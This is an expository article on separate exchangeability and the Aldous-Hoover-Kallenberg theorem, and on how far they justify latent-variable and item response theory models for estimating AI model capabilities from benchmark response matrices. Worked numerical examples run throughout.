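# Separate exchangeability of models and items in AI evaluation: what it justifies when capabilities are estimated

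## What does it mean for the rows and columns of an evaluation table to be exchangeable?

Separate exchangeability is the assumption that the probability of a table of random outcomes stays the same however one reorders its rows and, independently, its columns. In AI evaluation, the rows are models, the columns are test items such as exam questions or programming tasks, and each cell records how one model did on one item. Researchers use these tables to estimate a model's capabilities across all the tasks they care about, from a test that contains only a sample of them.

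Estimating capabilities from an evaluation table means inferring unobserved cells from observed ones, which requires an assumption about how the two resemble each other. Error bars on benchmark scores commonly rest on the strong assumption that results are fully independent. Separate exchangeability is a weaker assumption, but a theorem from around 1980 shows that it still implies a model with one hidden variable for each row and one for each column.

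### The response matrix

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls the table of results a response matrix. In a response matrix X, the entry X_ij is the result of model i on item j. This entry is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some benchmarks give partial credit or report the share of successful attempts.

Real response matrices vary widely in shape. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, where an AI system has to fix problems that users reported on GitHub, has 134 rows and 500 columns. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a test of ten-option exam questions, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses a matrix with more rows than columns, covering 5,055 models and 858 questions, from the records of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models.

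An AI agent works through a task in many steps and uses tools. When the system under test is an agent, the model runs inside a scaffold, the software that governs how it searches, which tools it can call and how it recovers from errors. Stanford AIMS Lab counts each pair of model and scaffold as a row, so SWE-Agent running Claude Sonnet 4 is one row, and the same model in a different scaffold would be another. An ability estimate from such a table partly reflects the scaffold.

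The response matrix also depends on the scoring conditions. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, has two prompt formats, and a model's score differs between them, so the same models and tasks yield two matrices. Some matrices have gaps. LiveCodeBench has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of its cells hold a result, because the older models ran on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the pattern of gaps gives information about their ability. The definitions below are for a table without gaps.

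### Exchangeable sequences and de Finetti's theorem

Each row of the table holds one model's results, X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, meaning that (X_1, ..., X_n) has the same distribution as (X_π(1), ..., X_π(n)) for every permutation π of the numbers 1 to n. For an infinite sequence, this must hold for every n.

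A coin example shows how this differs from independence. A mint makes two kinds of bent coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads with probability 0.6, the other with probability 0.9. Somebody picks a coin at random, cannot tell which kind it is, and flips it repeatedly. The chance of heads, heads, tails is

½ (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) + ½ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1125,

and the chance of heads, tails, heads is the same, since only the order of the factors changes. So the flips are exchangeable. They are not independent, however. The first flip lands heads with probability 0.75, but after one head the probability of another rises to 0.78, because the head is some evidence for the 0.9 coin.

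The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this form. Nature, so to speak, first picks a distribution at random and then makes independent draws from it. For outcomes of 0 and 1 the distribution is just a success probability θ, and the theorem gives the probability of any particular string with k ones among n results as

P(x_1, ..., x_n) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) ν(dθ),

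where ν is the distribution from which θ comes. In the coin example ν puts weight ½ on 0.6 and ½ on 0.9. As the sequence grows, the share of ones converges to θ. The theorem leaves a good deal open, as Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, point out: it gives no guidance on which ν to choose and no rate at which the share of ones converges.

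The sequence has to be infinite, because some finite exchangeable sequences cannot be produced by any choice of ν. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and we draw both. The two colours are exchangeable, since red-black and black-red are equally likely, but the first draw determines the second, so the draws are negatively correlated. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the covariance of any two members equals the variance of the hidden mean, so it cannot be negative. For the coins it is 0.0225.

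### Two permutations, one for each axis

A response matrix has two kinds of thing in it, models and items, and so it needs two permutations. It is separately exchangeable if, for every permutation π of the rows and every permutation σ of the columns,

(X_ij) has the same distribution as (X_π(i)σ(j)).

The rows and columns can be permuted independently of each other. Orbanz and Roy give the example of a table of film ratings, with users in the rows and films in the columns, where the order of the users or the films should not affect the probability of the table.

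Here is a small response matrix with three models and four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can reorder the models as 3, 2, 1 and the items as 4, 1, 3, 2, then renumber both lists from 1.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
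| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under separate exchangeability, these two tables have the same probability. They differ only in the order of whole rows and whole columns, so both have one item that all three models solved, one that none of them solved, and one model with three successes. The 3! × 4! = 144 ways to reorder the rows and columns all give different tables, and all 144 must be equally probable. The assumption does not fix their common probability, or the probability of tables that no reordering can produce, such as one in which every model solves exactly two items.

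### Three assumptions that resemble it

The strongest of the neighbouring assumptions is that the cells are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every cell then has the same chance p of holding a 1, whatever the other cells hold, so models do not differ in ability and items do not differ in difficulty. The toy table has six ones among its twelve cells. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each of the 924 possible tables with six ones has probability p^6 (1 − p)^6. A table in which one model solves every item and another solves none is therefore just as likely as one with the six successes spread evenly.

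Evaluators often assume some version of independence between results when they attach a confidence interval to a score. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) calls this assumption implausible for MMLU, a test that spans many academic subjects, because a model that does well in mathematics is very likely to do well in physics too. The paper replaces independence with a hierarchical form of exchangeability, under which results correlate positively. How much the objection matters depends on what one is uncertain about. The results in an infinite exchangeable row are independent given the hidden θ, so the extra uncertainty comes from not knowing θ.

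Joint exchangeability suits tables with the same entities on both axes. In a social network, person 5 has both a row and a column, and it makes no sense to renumber one without the other. A table is jointly exchangeable if its distribution stays the same when we apply the same permutation to its rows and columns. For example, if nobody counts as their own friend, the diagonal of the friendship table is all zeros. Renumbering the people keeps it that way, but shuffling the rows alone would move those zeros off the diagonal. Separate exchangeability is a stronger condition, so every separately exchangeable table is also jointly exchangeable. It is the natural condition for a response matrix, which has models on one axis and items on the other. Joint exchangeability would suit a table of head-to-head matches between models, since the same models appear on both axes.

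Row exchangeability is the assumption most easily confused with separate exchangeability. Donald and Swanson (2025) study it in *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays*. Whole rows are exchangeable, and the entries within each row can be reordered by a different permutation for each row. Their example is a broken souvenir machine that mangles every penny differently. Each row records the flips of one penny. Each penny has its own bias, and the machine may have a tendency, for example towards pennies that favour heads. But the third flip of one penny is unrelated to the third flip of another, so shuffling each row separately loses no information.

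In a benchmark, that symmetry would rule out differences in difficulty between items. Each model would have the same probability of success on every item. The next model would be no more likely to fail an item that all earlier models had failed than one they had all solved, because swapping those two entries in its row, with the other rows unchanged, would not change the table's probability. In the toy example, row exchangeability makes all 576 tables in which the three models score 3, 2 and 1 in some order equally probable. Row exchangeability implies separate exchangeability, but the converse is false.

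Whether items can be reordered separately for each model depends on how the evaluator collected the data. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Rebaudo, Lin and Müller, 2021) illustrates this with hospitals. If each hospital treats its own patients, patient 3 in one hospital is unrelated to patient 3 in another, and each hospital's list can be reordered separately. If the same patients attend every hospital, reordering the lists separately would break the link between one patient's records at different hospitals. In an evaluation, models correspond to hospitals and items to patients. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same items, so the items have to be reordered in the same way for all models, and two models' results on the same item may correlate more strongly than their results on two different items. If a test generated fresh questions for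 each model, each model's questions could be reordered separately.

### Exchangeable does not mean alike

Exchangeability allows items to differ in difficulty, and models in strength, by any amount. The symmetry concerns the probability distribution of the table before anyone knows which label belongs to which item or model. People often misunderstand this and reject exchangeability because some items are plainly harder than others and some models plainly stronger.

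Suppose the author of a benchmark tosses a fair coin for each item, writing an easy item on heads and a hard one on tails. Every model solves an easy item with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. An analyst who knows this procedure but has not seen the items gives every cell a probability of 0.5. Reordering the columns does not change the analyst's distribution, so the table is exchangeable, even though models are nine times as likely to solve an easy item as a hard one. The difference in difficulty makes results on the same item correlated. Two models both solve the same item with probability ½ (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41, whereas the probability that one solves item 1 and the other solves item 2 is only 0.25. Once one model has solved an item, the probability that the next model solves it rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Exchangeability therefore allows the analyst to learn about an item's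 difficulty from the results.

The worked solution *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6* makes the same point with the divorce rates of eight American states. The reader knows that Utah and Nevada are among the eight, but not which rate belongs to which state. The reader may well expect those two rates to be far from the others, with Nevada's perhaps very high. But without labels, the reader has no reason to expect the extreme value in the third position rather than the sixth, so an exchangeable distribution is appropriate. It would no longer be appropriate if the reader learned that the sixth state was Nevada.

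The same goes for benchmarks. The symmetry breaks when we know something tied to the labels, for example that the test lists its items from easy to hard or that row 12 is a later version of the model in row 11.

### A property of the source, or a judgement

Statisticians read the assumption in two ways. The mathematics is the same for both, but whoever adopts it takes on different obligations.

Orbanz and Roy treat exchangeability as "an assumption on the data source, rather than the data". To call the source exchangeable is to hold that samples of any finite size from it would have the symmetry. Anyone can make a finite response matrix symmetric by shuffling its rows and columns at random, whatever the results, but this gives no information about item 501 of SWE-bench Verified or about a 135th agent. An analyst who assumes the source is exchangeable therefore has to describe a process that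 could have produced more items and more models, and argue that the later ones would have been like the earlier ones. This is a claim about the world, so evidence can count against it. The process for items might be a procedure for selecting GitHub issues, but it is harder to say what the process for models is.

For de Finetti and the statistician Dennis Lindley, exchangeability is a judgement that a person makes. De Finetti regarded it as the limiting case in which the "analogy" between events is complete. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, holds that every probability belongs to somebody and depends on what that person knows. On this view, a statistical model describes "only a relationship between you and that world", and it is a mistake to speak of the true model. Two analysts can therefore disagree about the same response matrix without either being wrong. An analyst who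 receives it with the names removed may judge the rows exchangeable, while a colleague who knows the names and which models share a developer may not.

Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, give the judgement a definite purpose, which is to infer from the units one has data on to a new unit. The new unit is exchangeable with the old ones if the enlarged set is exchangeable, and with many old units, the probability for the new one is then the frequency among them. The inference therefore depends on which old units the new one is grouped with. In their example, 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. Half of the treated patients recover, against 40% of the untreated. But among both men and women, the untreated do better by ten percentage points. The overall comparison favours the treatment because most of the treated patients were men, who recover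 more often whether or not they are treated. Lindley and Novick conclude that it is better not to treat a new patient. They then apply the same numbers to plants, replacing treatment and control with two varieties, recovery with high yield, and men and women with tall and short plants. Here the variety with the better overall yield seems the right one to plant, even though it does worse among both tall and short plants. The figures are identical in the two cases, so they cannot determine which comparison to use. Similarly, the figures in the MMLU-Pro table cannot determine whether a new AI model belongs with all 48 models there or only with those of similar size or date.

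An analyst who treats exchangeability as a judgement therefore has to ask what they know about the labels and whether they would be indifferent to swapping two rows or two columns. Rebaudo and colleagues add that a reasonable investigator would not assume a symmetry that ignores known features of the experimental design.

Judging the rows exchangeable also constrains predictions about future agents. Suppose the rows are in order of testing, and on some item the first 67 agents fail and the last 67 succeed. Someone who judges the rows exchangeable must make the same prediction for the next agent as if the failures and successes had been mixed together, though most people would want to predict a success. On the source reading, the run of successes is evidence that the assumption was false. A strict follower of de Finetti cannot draw that conclusion, because conditioning an exchangeable distribution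 on data never makes the order of past results matter. They have to decide before seeing the data whether order could be informative.

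## What does the Aldous-Hoover-Kallenberg theorem say?

De Finetti's theorem turns an exchangeable sequence into independent draws with a hidden success probability. The Aldous-Hoover-Kallenberg theorem, which most authors shorten to the Aldous-Hoover theorem, does something similar for tables. It concerns an array with infinitely many rows and columns, of which a response matrix is one corner. Such an array is separately exchangeable if and only if there is a function f for which

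(X_ij) has the same distribution as (f(α, U_i, V_j, W_ij)),

where α, the U_i, the V_j and the W_ij are all independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

### The four variables

α is a single number for the whole table. U_i belongs to row i and affects every result of model i, while V_j belongs to column j and affects every model's result on item j. W_ij affects one cell only. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, read the four as an overall effect, a row effect, a column effect and an individual effect.

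W_ij represents whatever affects only model i's result on item j. Part of it is chance in how the model generates its answer, which could differ on a second run. Another part may be lasting, for example if the model misreads that question every time. One result per cell is not enough to separate the two.

De Finetti's theorem has the same form with fewer variables. Aldous (2009), in *More Uses of Exchangeability*, writes each member of an infinite exchangeable sequence as a function of a uniform random number shared by all members and another of its own. In the previous section's bent-coin example, the shared number determines which coin is flipped, and flip i lands heads if its own number is below that coin's probability of heads. Towsner (2023), in *An Aldous-Hoover Theorem for Radon Distributions*, describes this as splitting the randomness into a global part and a local part. A table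 has two more levels between these, one for rows and one for columns.

The uniform distribution is only a convention. Orbanz and Roy point out that Gaussian variables would work equally well, with f adjusted to match. The theorem also covers outcomes other than 0 and 1, such as partial credit or running times. Because it is about distributions, it implies only that a simulation using such numbers would produce every possible table with the same probability as the real source, not that a language model contains a number U_i.

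### An example with two kinds of model and two kinds of item

Suppose each model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each item is equally likely to be easy or hard, all independently. The probabilities of success are as follows.

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weak model | 0.7 | 0.1 |

To write this in the theorem's form, let model i be strong if U_i is below ½ and weak otherwise, and let item j be easy if V_j is below ½ and hard otherwise. The table gives the probability p for each pair of types, and f equals 1 if W_ij is below p and 0 otherwise. For example, U_1 = 0.31 and V_1 = 0.84 give a strong model and a hard item, so p is 0.5. If W_11 is 0.42, the model solves the item. In this example, f does not yet depend on α.

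### Who proved what

The question arose from two-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a table into row effects and column effects. Diaconis and Janson (2007) report in *Graph limits and exchangeable random graphs* that early workers expected a formula like de Finetti's, perhaps with a two-dimensional integral, but the answer was more complicated. Aldous explains in the 2009 survey how one might guess it. The symmetry holds for a table of independent entries, a table in which every entry is the same random variable, and a table whose entries are a function of row and column variables. Combining these gives the four-variable formula, and it is natural to conjecture that this formula covers every case when nobody can think of another construction.

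The logician Douglas Hoover proved the conjecture in a 1979 preprint. The probabilist David Aldous proved it independently, and his *Representations for partially exchangeable arrays of random variables* (1981) gave the version for separate permutations of rows and columns. Aldous also used the result to characterise random matrices whose distribution stays the same under rotation, which confirmed a conjecture by the statistician Philip Dawid. The mathematician John Kingman then found a much simpler version of Aldous's proof. Hoover's proof was hard for probabilists to follow because it relies heavily on symbolic logic and on nonstandard analysis, which works with infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. Hoover also worked out when two different functions f produce the same distribution.

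Olav Kallenberg made these results part of ordinary probability theory. His *On the representation theorem for exchangeable arrays* (1989) gave an elementary proof of Hoover's criterion for two functions to be equivalent, and added further criteria. He later extended the theory systematically, including to arrays with more than two indices, and his 2005 monograph *Probabilistic Symmetries and Invariance Principles* is now the standard reference. An array with three indices would suit an evaluation that runs every model on every item in each of several scaffolds, provided the scaffolds are exchangeable too.

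### Why the formula implies the symmetry

One direction of the theorem is easy. Suppose that X_ij = f(α, U_i, V_j, W_ij), and take any permutation π of the rows and any permutation σ of the columns. The reordered table has the entries

X_π(i)σ(j) = f(α, U_π(i), V_σ(j), W_π(i)σ(j)).

The U_π(i) are the old row variables in a new order, so they are still independent and uniform. The same holds for the column variables V_σ(j) and the cell variables W_π(i)σ(j), because each cell still has its own variable. The whole collection therefore has the same joint distribution as before. Applying the same function f to the old and new collections gives two tables with the same distribution, so the table is separately exchangeable. A table that only has the same distribution as one built from the formula is also separately exchangeable, since separate exchangeability is a property of the distribution.

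This argument would fail if the columns were permuted differently in each row, because the entries in one column of the reordered table would no longer share a column variable.

### Why the symmetry implies hidden variables

The converse is the hard part. There is a short derivation from the corresponding theorem for jointly exchangeable arrays, the kind with the same entities on both axes. That theorem has the form

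X_ij = f(α, U_i, U_j, W_{i,j}) in distribution,

with a single sequence of U's for both axes. The variable W_{i,j} belongs to the unordered pair of i and j.

Orbanz and Roy obtain the separate case by choosing rows and columns that do not overlap. Take the odd-numbered rows and the even-numbered columns of a separately exchangeable array. By the symmetry, the smaller array has the same distribution as the full one:

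(X_ij) has the same distribution as (X_(2i−1)(2j)).

A separately exchangeable array is also jointly exchangeable, so by the joint theorem the entries on the right have the form f(α, U_(2i−1), U_(2j), W_{2i−1,2j}). The rows use only odd-numbered U's and the columns only even-numbered ones, so renaming U_(2i−1) as U_i and U_(2j) as V_j gives two independent sequences. Each cell also has its own W, because no two cells correspond to the same pair of numbers.

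This takes the joint theorem for granted, so it does not explain why hidden variables exist in the first place. The following argument does, at least informally. Since the array is infinite, we can set aside infinitely many models and infinitely many items as a reserve. Three sets of results then help to predict the result of model i on item j, neither of which is in the reserve:

- the results of the reserve models on the reserve items;
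- the results of model i on the reserve items;
- the results of the reserve models on item j.

Once we know all of these, no other cell in the array improves the prediction. If we add one more model to the reserve, it still has infinitely many models, so by exchangeability the reserve results have the same joint distribution with X_ij as before. The best prediction of X_ij therefore has the same average squared error. Extra information that leaves this error unchanged must also leave the best prediction unchanged. The same reasoning applies to extra items, so each cell is independent of all the others given the reserve results.

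α corresponds to the reserve models' results on the reserve items. U_i corresponds to the information added by model i's results on the reserve items, and V_j to the information added by the reserve models' results on item j. W_ij corresponds to any remaining uncertainty about model i's result on item j. In the example, a strong model solves 70% of the reserve items in the long run and a weak one 40%, while 80% of the reserve models solve an easy item and 30% a hard one. We can therefore tell from the reserve results whether model i is strong or weak and whether item j is easy or hard, and the only uncertainty left is that of a coin toss with a known probability.

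The last step, which Fortini and Petrone call "coding", replaces these records with uniform random numbers. A number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many digits, enough to encode an infinite record of results, and a suitable function of a uniform random number can have any distribution. *A de Finetti-type representation of joint hierarchically exchangeable arrays* (2020) attributes the same plan to Kallenberg's book, which first proves conditional independence and then uses coding lemmas to introduce the uniform variables.

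The row variable U_i thus summarizes how model i would do on infinitely many other items from the same source. If the source supplies only Python exercises, U_i contains information about the model's knowledge of chemistry only as far as that knowledge shows in Python exercises.

### Binary results and the response function

When every result is 0 or 1, the theorem takes a simpler form. Fix α and average over W_ij, and all that matters is the probability that a model with row variable u solves an item with column variable v. This is the response function φ(u, v). In the example it has four flat blocks, with the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. One can generate any separately exchangeable table of zeros and ones in three steps:

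1. Draw a response function φ at random from some distribution ν.
2. Draw a uniform U_i for each model and a uniform V_j for each item.
3. For each cell, toss a coin that lands on 1 with probability φ(U_i, V_j).

Given φ, the probability of a particular table x with m rows and n columns is

P(x | φ) = ∫ ∏_ij φ(u_i, v_j)^(x_ij) (1 − φ(u_i, v_j))^(1 − x_ij) du_1 ... du_m dv_1 ... dv_n,

and averaging this over ν gives the overall probability. De Finetti's formula has a single unknown number θ where this one has an unknown function on the unit square, as well as a separate integral for every model and every item.

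The coins in step 3 are independent, so the results are independent of each other given φ, the row variables and the column variables. Psychometricians call this local independence. It is normally an assumption of item response theory (IRT), a family of models in which success depends on a person's ability and on properties of the item, such as its difficulty. Here it follows from the symmetry and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

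The theorem gives independence only when we condition on both the model variables and the item variables. Suppose we know that two models are strong, so each solves easy items with probability 0.9 and hard items with probability 0.5, but we don't know whether an item is easy or hard. If both are equally likely, each model solves it with probability ½ (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.7. Independence would give a probability of 0.49 that both do, but the true probability is ½ (0.81 + 0.25) = 0.53. The theorem also requires conditioning on everything in U_i, which may be far more than a single ability score. IRT models usually make the stronger assumption that responses are independent given one ability or a few.

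### How the variance splits

The response function determines how much of the variation in a table comes from each source. Write a(u) for the average of φ(u, v) over all items, b(v) for its average over all models, and μ for its average over both. Then, with φ fixed,

Var(X_ij) = Var(a(U_i)) + Var(b(V_j)) + Var(φ(U_i, V_j) − a(U_i) − b(V_j) + μ) + E[φ(U_i, V_j)(1 − φ(U_i, V_j))].

The terms measure differences between models, differences between items, the interaction between the two, and the noise in a single cell.

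In the example, μ is 0.55. Strong models solve 70% of items on average and weak ones 40%, which is 0.15 above and below μ, so the variance due to models is 0.15² = 0.0225. Easy items have an average success rate of 80% and hard ones 30%, which is 0.25 above and below μ, so the variance due to items is 0.25² = 0.0625.

If the two effects added up, a strong model would solve an easy item with probability 0.55 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.95. The true probability is 0.9, which is 0.05 lower. The other three combinations also differ from their sums by 0.05, so the interaction contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance. A coin with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which averages ¼ (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09) = 0.16 over the four combinations.

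| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.0225 | 9% |
| Items | 0.0625 | 25% |
| Interaction | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Cell noise | 0.1600 | 65% |
| Total | 0.2475 | 100% |

The total equals 0.55 × 0.45, as it must for a result that is 1 with probability 0.55.

Two results in the same row share U_i. Given U_i, they are independent with mean a(U_i), so their covariance is the variance of a(U_i), or 0.0225. As a check, a model solves both of two items with probability ½ (0.7² + 0.4²) = 0.325, which exceeds 0.55² = 0.3025 by 0.0225. Two results in the same column share V_j, and their covariance is 0.0625. Two results that share neither a row nor a column have covariance 0.

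These covariances affect error bars, and an analyst who treats all cells as independent ignores them. Neither the interaction nor the cell noise contributes to the covariance between different cells, so the two are harder to tell apart. Running every model on every item a second time would help separate them. If W_ij were pure run-to-run chance, two runs of the same cell would have covariance 0.0225 + 0.0625 + 0.0025 = 0.0875.

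### One matrix, one draw of α

So far α has had no effect. Now suppose that a program grades the answers and that α determines whether it has a fault, which happens with probability ½. The faulty program rejects each right answer with probability ½, so the four success probabilities fall to 0.45, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.05, and their average falls from 0.55 to 0.275.

Before seeing any results, an analyst who knows all this expects cells to be correlated even when they share neither a model nor an item. Each cell is a 1 with probability 0.4125. After one success, the probability that a different model succeeds on a different item rises to 0.458, because the first success is evidence that the grader works. The covariance of the two cells is 0.0189, which equals the variance of the average success rate across the two cases.

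An array is dissociated if blocks that share no rows or columns are independent, as in the original example. The array is dissociated if f does not depend on α. *Markovian dynamics of exchangeable arrays* (2018) states that every exchangeable array is a mixture of dissociated ones. The version with the unreliable grader is not dissociated, but it is a mixture of two dissociated arrays, one for each state of the grader.

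Lauritzen (2003), in *Rasch Models with Exchangeable Rows and Columns*, gives two equivalent descriptions of a dissociated array, both from Aldous. The first is that its distribution is not a mixture of two different separately exchangeable distributions. The second is that an event has probability 0 or 1 if it depends only on the entries left after removing the first n rows and columns, however large n is. The event that the long-run success rate exceeds 0.4 is of this kind, but with the unreliable grader it has probability ½, so the array is not dissociated.

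A real response matrix comes from one draw of α. With more models and items under the same grader, its average approaches only one of the two values, 0.55 or 0.275. A matrix from the faulty grader looks exactly like one from a sound grader with harder items. The data can therefore provide information about the φ that occurred, but almost none about ν, the distribution it came from. Learning about ν would require many matrices with separate draws of α.

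Orbanz and Roy explain that a Bayesian model of an exchangeable array amounts to a prior distribution over functions, and this prior plays the role of ν. A non-Bayesian statistician can instead treat φ as fixed but unknown and estimate it, though any conclusion holds only for further results under the same conditions.

### Many functions give the same distribution

Different response functions can produce tables with the same distribution. In the example, strong models have U_i below ½. If we replace φ(u, v) with φ(1 − u, v), strong models have U_i above ½ instead. But 1 − U_i is also uniform, so the table's distribution stays the same.

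The same holds for every measure-preserving map, which is a map T such that T(U) is uniform whenever U is. One such map cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal strips and shuffles them. After the shuffle, a model with row variable 0.05 may be strong, one with 0.15 weak and one with 0.25 strong. The analyst can relabel the column variable in the same way, independently of the row variable. A model with U_i = 0.8 therefore need not be better than one with U_i = 0.3, and the distance between the two values does not measure a difference in capability.

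The full function f allows even more freedom than φ. For example, one can replace W_ij with the fractional part of W_ij + U_i, which is still uniform and independent of the other variables. Averaging over W_ij removes this ambiguity, but the ambiguity in U and V remains.

Orbanz and Roy show that sorting the models by average success rate and the items by difficulty does not fix this in general. Suppose half the models specialise in law and half in mathematics, the items are split in the same way, and a model solves an item with probability 0.9 in its own subject and 0.1 in the other. Every model and every item then has an average of 0.5, so the averages cannot be used to sort them. A table of fair coin tosses has the same averages but a quite different distribution.

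Diaconis and Janson report that, according to Hoover's result, relabelling is the only source of ambiguity in φ. This claim needs care, because two equivalent functions need not be relabellings of each other. Suppose a model's chance of success increases with a hidden quantity q, which is uniform between 0 and 1. We can compute q as the fractional part of 2U_i, so that each value of q comes from two values of U_i, or as the fractional part of 3U_i, so that each comes from three. Both versions give q the same distribution, and both are relabellings of the simple version q = U_i. But a map from the version with three values to the version with two would have to divide three equally likely values into two equally likely groups, which is impossible. In the 2009 survey, Aldous calls uniqueness "surprisingly subtle" and thanks a referee for correcting a blunder about it in his first draft.

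The ambiguity affects what it makes sense to estimate. Lee, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Blind Regression via Nearest Neighbors under Latent Variable Models*, conclude that estimating the function is not a well-defined problem, and they estimate the expected value of each cell instead. For model 1 and item 1 in the running example, that value is the probability that the model solves the item, which is 0.5 under every labelling.

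### What a growing table reveals

For an exchangeable sequence, the share of ones converges to θ. Kallenberg proved a corresponding law of large numbers for arrays, which Orbanz and Roy state for the special case of graphs. To apply it to a response matrix, we divide the unit square into a grid with one rectangle per cell and give each rectangle its cell's value, 0 or 1. The resulting checkerboard is itself a response function. We generate a new table from it by picking rows and columns of the observed matrix at random, with repetition, and copying the entries where they meet. As the observed matrix gains models and items, the distribution of such tables converges, with probability 1, to the distribution that the true φ defines.

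In practice, the frequencies of small patterns therefore converge as the matrix grows. In a very large matrix from the running example, with the grader working, two randomly chosen models will both succeed on two randomly chosen items about 14.4% of the time. If the cells were independent with the same average, the figure would be 0.55^4, or 9.2%. The frequencies of all such patterns, in blocks of every size, together determine φ up to relabelling.

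The result recovers φ only up to equivalent versions, which all fit the data equally well. The checkerboard approaches φ only in averages over large groups of models and items. Where strong models meet hard items, for example, φ is 0.5. Every rectangle there is either 0 or 1, however large the matrix becomes, but averages over large groups approach 0.5. Graph theorists therefore compare two functions with the cut distance. This is the largest difference between the functions' totals over any set of rows and any set of columns, after relabeling one function to match the other as closely as possible.

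Convergence in the limit also does not show how large a matrix needs to be. For an exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones, the predicted probability of the next success converges to θ as well, but in 2024 Fortini and Petrone knew of only one comparable result for arrays, and it was unpublished.

Lee and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. They estimate cells by finding rows with similar results on the items they have in common. In a table with m rows and n columns, the estimates converge to the true values if the share of observed cells is at least the larger of m^(−1+δ) and n^(−1/2+δ), for some δ above 0. The proof assumes that similar hidden variables give similar expected results, which separate exchangeability does not imply, and that cells are missing purely at random. The LiveCodeBench matrix violates the second assumption because its gaps are among the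 older models.

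## Does the theorem justify a single ability score?

The Aldous-Hoover theorem assigns each model one random number, U_i, but it does not justify treating U_i as the model's ability, because U_i may combine hundreds of traits. To get a single ability score, an analyst has to add assumptions about the response function φ that do not follow from separate exchangeability.

### One number can encode many traits

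If U_i is 0.72854193..., we can form 0.7849... from the digits in odd positions and 0.2513... from those in even positions. The digits of a uniform random number are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the two new numbers are also uniform and independent of each other. One could determine how well the model programs and the other how well it reads images. The theorem permits this because it places almost no regularity conditions on φ.

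The digits of one uniform number can be split into several numbers, one for each trait, and splitting them further gives more traits. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes ability in mathematics alone with 35 dimensions. A table generated from 35 such abilities still has the theorem's form, with one uniform number per row.

### Two kinds of model that change places

Here is a response function with two types of model, equally common, and two types of item.

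| | Programming item | Image item |
|---|---|---|
| Type A model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Type B model | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The theorem does not justify a single ability score. If models of types A and B are drawn independently, and programming and image items are also drawn independently, the resulting table is separately exchangeable. But if type A is better at programming and type B is better at images, no relabelling of U_i, the theorem's variable for model i, makes the probability of success rise with U_i on both types of item.

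We can still average over items. If half the items are about programming, type A solves 60% of them and type B 55%. If only a quarter are about programming, type A solves 50% and type B 57.5%. The two types tie when programming makes up 40% of the items. Each average is a sound prediction of accuracy on further items from the same source, but the ranking depends on the mix of items as well as on the models.

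### Dimension, monotonicity and functional form

IRT models usually assume that one trait θ is enough to describe a test-taker. On its own, this assumption rules nothing out, because U_i is already a single real number and the results are independent given U_i and the item variables. It restricts the results only when combined with monotonicity, which means that the probability of solving each item never falls as θ rises. Yuan and Clarke, in *Manifest Characterization and Testing for Certain Latent Properties*, call a test one-dimensional if a single trait gives both local independence and monotonicity. If model 1 then has a higher θ than model 2, it is at least as likely to solve each item, which rules out the table above.

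A functional form adds an assumption about the curve that links θ to the probability of success. Most IRT models use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. The common IRT models are all special cases of φ. In this table, d is an item's difficulty and s is its slope, which psychometricians call discrimination.

| Model | Log-odds of φ(u, v) | What u encodes | What v encodes |
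|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | θ(u) − d(v) | one ability | difficulty |
| Two-parameter logistic (2PL) | s(v) [θ(u) − d(v)] | one ability | difficulty and slope |
| Multidimensional (MIRT) | s(v) [K_1(v)θ_1(u) + ... + K_D(v)θ_D(u) − d(v)] | D abilities | difficulty, slope and D loadings |

For instance, abilities have a normal distribution if θ(u) is the u-th quantile of that distribution. The 2PL model needs both a difficulty and a slope for each item, and the digit trick lets the single number V_j encode both. In a multidimensional model, the loadings K determine how much each ability counts on an item, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

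The previous section's example, with strong and weak models and easy and hard items, shows how the Rasch and 2PL models differ. A strong model's log-odds are 2.20 on easy items and 0 on hard ones, while a weak model's are 0.85 and −2.20. Moving from easy to hard items lowers the log-odds by 2.20 for the strong model and 3.04 for the weak one. In a Rasch model, these drops would have to be equal. The 2PL model fits the example exactly, with abilities of 1 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one, and slopes of 1.35 for easy items and 2.20 for hard ones.

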